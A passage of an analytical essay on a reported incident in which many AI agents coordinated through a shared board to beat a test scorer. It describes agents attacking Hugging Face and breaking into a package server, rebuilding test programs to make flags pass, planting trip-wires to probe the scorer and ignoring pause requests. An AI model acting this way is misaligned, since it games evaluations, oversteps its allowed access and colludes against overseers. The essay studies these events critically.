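A more direct test of whether a group depends on its coordinator is to remove the coordinator. In a star, the other members lose contact and the work stops, while in a ring, the missing agent's neighbours each lose one link and the other agents carry on.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably killed the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and all of them were gone by early that morning. Activity related to the attack then fell sharply.

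The drop in messages after the leaders disappeared does not show that the group couldn't function without them. Many ordinary agents disappeared in the same hour, which would have reduced the number of messages with or without leaders. The attack had also found nothing useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. PHASEONE[big] had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it assigned to look found no such connection, shortly before its own transcript ends.

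Comparing messages per remaining agent would solve part of this problem. Suppose 500 agents were sending 1,000 messages an hour, and 300 of them stopped, including every coordinator. If the other 200 then sent 400 messages an hour, each would be as active as before, and losing the coordinators would have made no difference to their activity. If they sent only 100, something besides the number of agents must have changed, though it could still be the disappointing results.

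An experimenter could get better evidence by running several copies of the group, stopping only the coordinator in some and only an equally active agent that gave no assignments in others. Work might slow down in both cases because the group had lost a productive member, so only the difference between them would show how much the coordination helped.

On 13 July, an agent called CDA23 became an important coordinator of the remaining agents on the package server, mainly in renewed attempts to break into the server itself, which succeeded that day. It was also the first agent known to have signed its messages cryptographically, and Wijk and colleagues think it did this largely so that others could trust its orders. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures. Because the messages were still on the server, the group's customs could outlast the agents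 that started them.

### "Swarm" or "hierarchy"?

Axios describes a "swarm" that organised itself into a "sprawling hierarchy". There is good evidence for some hierarchy. When JAN183411 asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, one agent reasoned that it "need respect JAN hold". Another agreed to risk its task partly because "We should obey collective." PHASEONE[big] gave orders to agents, which divided them up among others.

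The coordinators on the board had little more than persuasion, whereas a company manager can usually take action against staff who ignore instructions. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and budget, which a coordinator couldn't take away. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had "ignored our pause requests". Another agent said it would go ahead with a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds.

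At other times the agents managed without a boss. In one team, only agent B was allowed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, its teammate D worried about breaking the rule, checked what the team had done in a similar case, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D replaced the file. B later came back, thanked D and let D keep the job. Both agents were following a group rule, and neither had authority over the other.

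"Hierarchy" therefore describes many of the projects better than the whole group. For a time, PHASEONE[big] had more influence than any other agent, but it arrived late and didn't lead the group's largest operation. The group was decentralised in the sense that no single agent decided what the whole group did. Morris's preferred word, "tribe", allows for leaders and customs but doesn't specify how much the leaders controlled.

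The group was less clearly a swarm in the strict sense, which also requires the order to arise from local interaction. Every agent could in principle read the whole board, but the main list alone had reached 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July, so most agents probably responded to only a small part of the board. However, some agents used what they read to plan for hundreds of others, which ants can't do for their colony. The rush to join the Hugging Face attack looks fairly swarm-like, but the later assignment of agents to lanes doesn't.

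### What the group achieved

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. At least 24,778 of the messages were replies that named a sender or recipient, so the agents were clearly interacting with each other. The number of messages doesn't show what they achieved together, but Wijk and colleagues make the stronger claim that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. OpenAI likewise concludes that sharing discoveries and computing power let the agents achieve much more than any one of them might have alone.

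Wijk and colleagues list among the milestones the information from the trip-wires and modified versions of many of the test's programs. The agents had rebuilt these programs so that the specified flaw would lead to the flag, and aimed to get the test to load them in place of the originals. They also built shared tools, including a system that recorded when their containers reset.

Many of these results depended on agents willing to risk failing their own tasks, and PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find them. The recruiters favoured agents with little budget left and agents that had already seen the flag and believed this disqualified them, which the agents called being "poisoned". In one experiment, a volunteer would try to bring down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether the modified version would replace it. If that failed, the volunteer would almost certainly be unable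 to finish its task. Another agent authorised one such test on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

Some of the volunteers needed persuading. KAM1196A promised to run a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. ARVO36861B urged it to honour the commitment, arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it ran the test.

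In another case, an agent called 62370 encouraged 53927 to try to force its own container to reset. The attempt seems to have ended 53927's run. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents worked out that 53927 wasn't coming back and warned everyone not to repeat the test. They had learned something useful by losing one member, which is hard to explain if every agent cared only about its own score. The sacrifice may not have been large, though, because many of the volunteers thought they would fail anyway.

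The trip-wires are the best candidate for something a single agent couldn't do. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no amount of computing would have let it see how the scorer handled that answer. But a persistent agent working alone could leave a trip-wire in one run and read the result in the next, as long as something carried the message over. The agents on the server needed other agents because OpenAI had given each of them one run and no memory afterwards.

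It is harder to tell how impressive the other milestones were. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they would need further experiments to judge the difficulty, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. For example, the agents spent a lot of effort predicting when containers would reset. They repeatedly saw patterns that weren't there, and one agent persuaded others to hurry their plans before a wave of resets that didn't come.

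During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the group also failed at its main aim, which was to find a general way past the check it believed existed. OpenAI's scorer didn't include that check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag the group had worked out on the first night. According to OpenAI, all the later effort did not improve the agents' scores. The board may have made things worse for some agents by spreading the warning that a flag alone wouldn't count. An isolated agent that found the same trick and hadn't read the paper might have just submitted its answer.

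### A comparison with equal computing

More than a thousand agents ran for up to several days and used a great deal of computing, so it isn't surprising that they did more than a single agent could. Finding out what their contact contributed would require a comparison with agents that had the same total computing but no contact with each other.

One comparison would use the same number of agents, with the same tasks and budgets but no message board. If some of these agents also reached the milestones, the group's success would be due more to the number of attempts than to cooperation. Another would use a single agent that had the whole group's budget and could save notes between runs. Suppose the connected group reached a milestone in nine trials out of ten, the isolated agents in one, and the single agent in eight. Access to earlier findings would then have mattered a great deal, but it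 would have made little difference whether they came from other agents or from the agent's own notes.

If 1,200 agents worked for an average of one day each, a single agent working at the same speed would need more than three years to do as much. An experimenter would have to decide whether to match the total computing, the time available or both, because a group could finish sooner without being able to do anything that a single agent couldn't eventually do. Park and colleagues found that a team with a shared directory did as well as four times as many agents working separately, which suggests that contact between agents can help a lot. But their tasks had a clear measure of progress, whereas the package-server agents were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them.

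OpenAI may already have some of the data for the first comparison. It launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of them never used the board. It would be fairer to compare agents that had the same task and budget, because those with an impossible task or a large budget were more likely to find the board. Even then, the agents that found it may have been those that searched hardest for a way to cheat.

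A rerun with the original model isn't currently possible because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model. They also couldn't easily use Riedl's measure of synergy, which needs comparable data from every agent in every round. So the claim that the group did more than its members could do alone is well supported for information that reached the board after a run had ended, but is still largely a matter of judgement for the rest.

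### AI agents investigating AI agents

Most of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People checked the most important claims where they could. In a post on X, Greenblatt, one of the three, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" and said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

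Wijk and colleagues warn that their analysts may have exaggerated "the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". The analysts tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the agents often wrote about teams, owners and deadlines as if they were highly coordinated. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 5% of the agents' activity. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule this out.

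Greenblatt writes that the investigators learned the story of PHASEONE[big] only on their third and last visit to OpenAI, after they had received a much larger set of transcripts. They had first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, not an agent's name. They could have missed other coordinators in the same way, especially ones that used several names or gave few explicit orders.

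The transcripts Wijk and colleagues eventually had contain a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Many lack a small part of the run, and some stop early. The researchers also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. When they checked these against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent seem to have copied an idea that it had first.

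OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. Wijk and colleagues could therefore say little about how the agents had learned to cooperate, or about the boards that agents had been using since May. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report before publication, but they state that the report identifies every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, so its agreement with them is weaker support than a separate investigation would have been.

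Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript twice, once for large joint projects and once for team structures and coordination. These searches are some of the most relevant analysis, but the researchers didn't have time to read much of the output.
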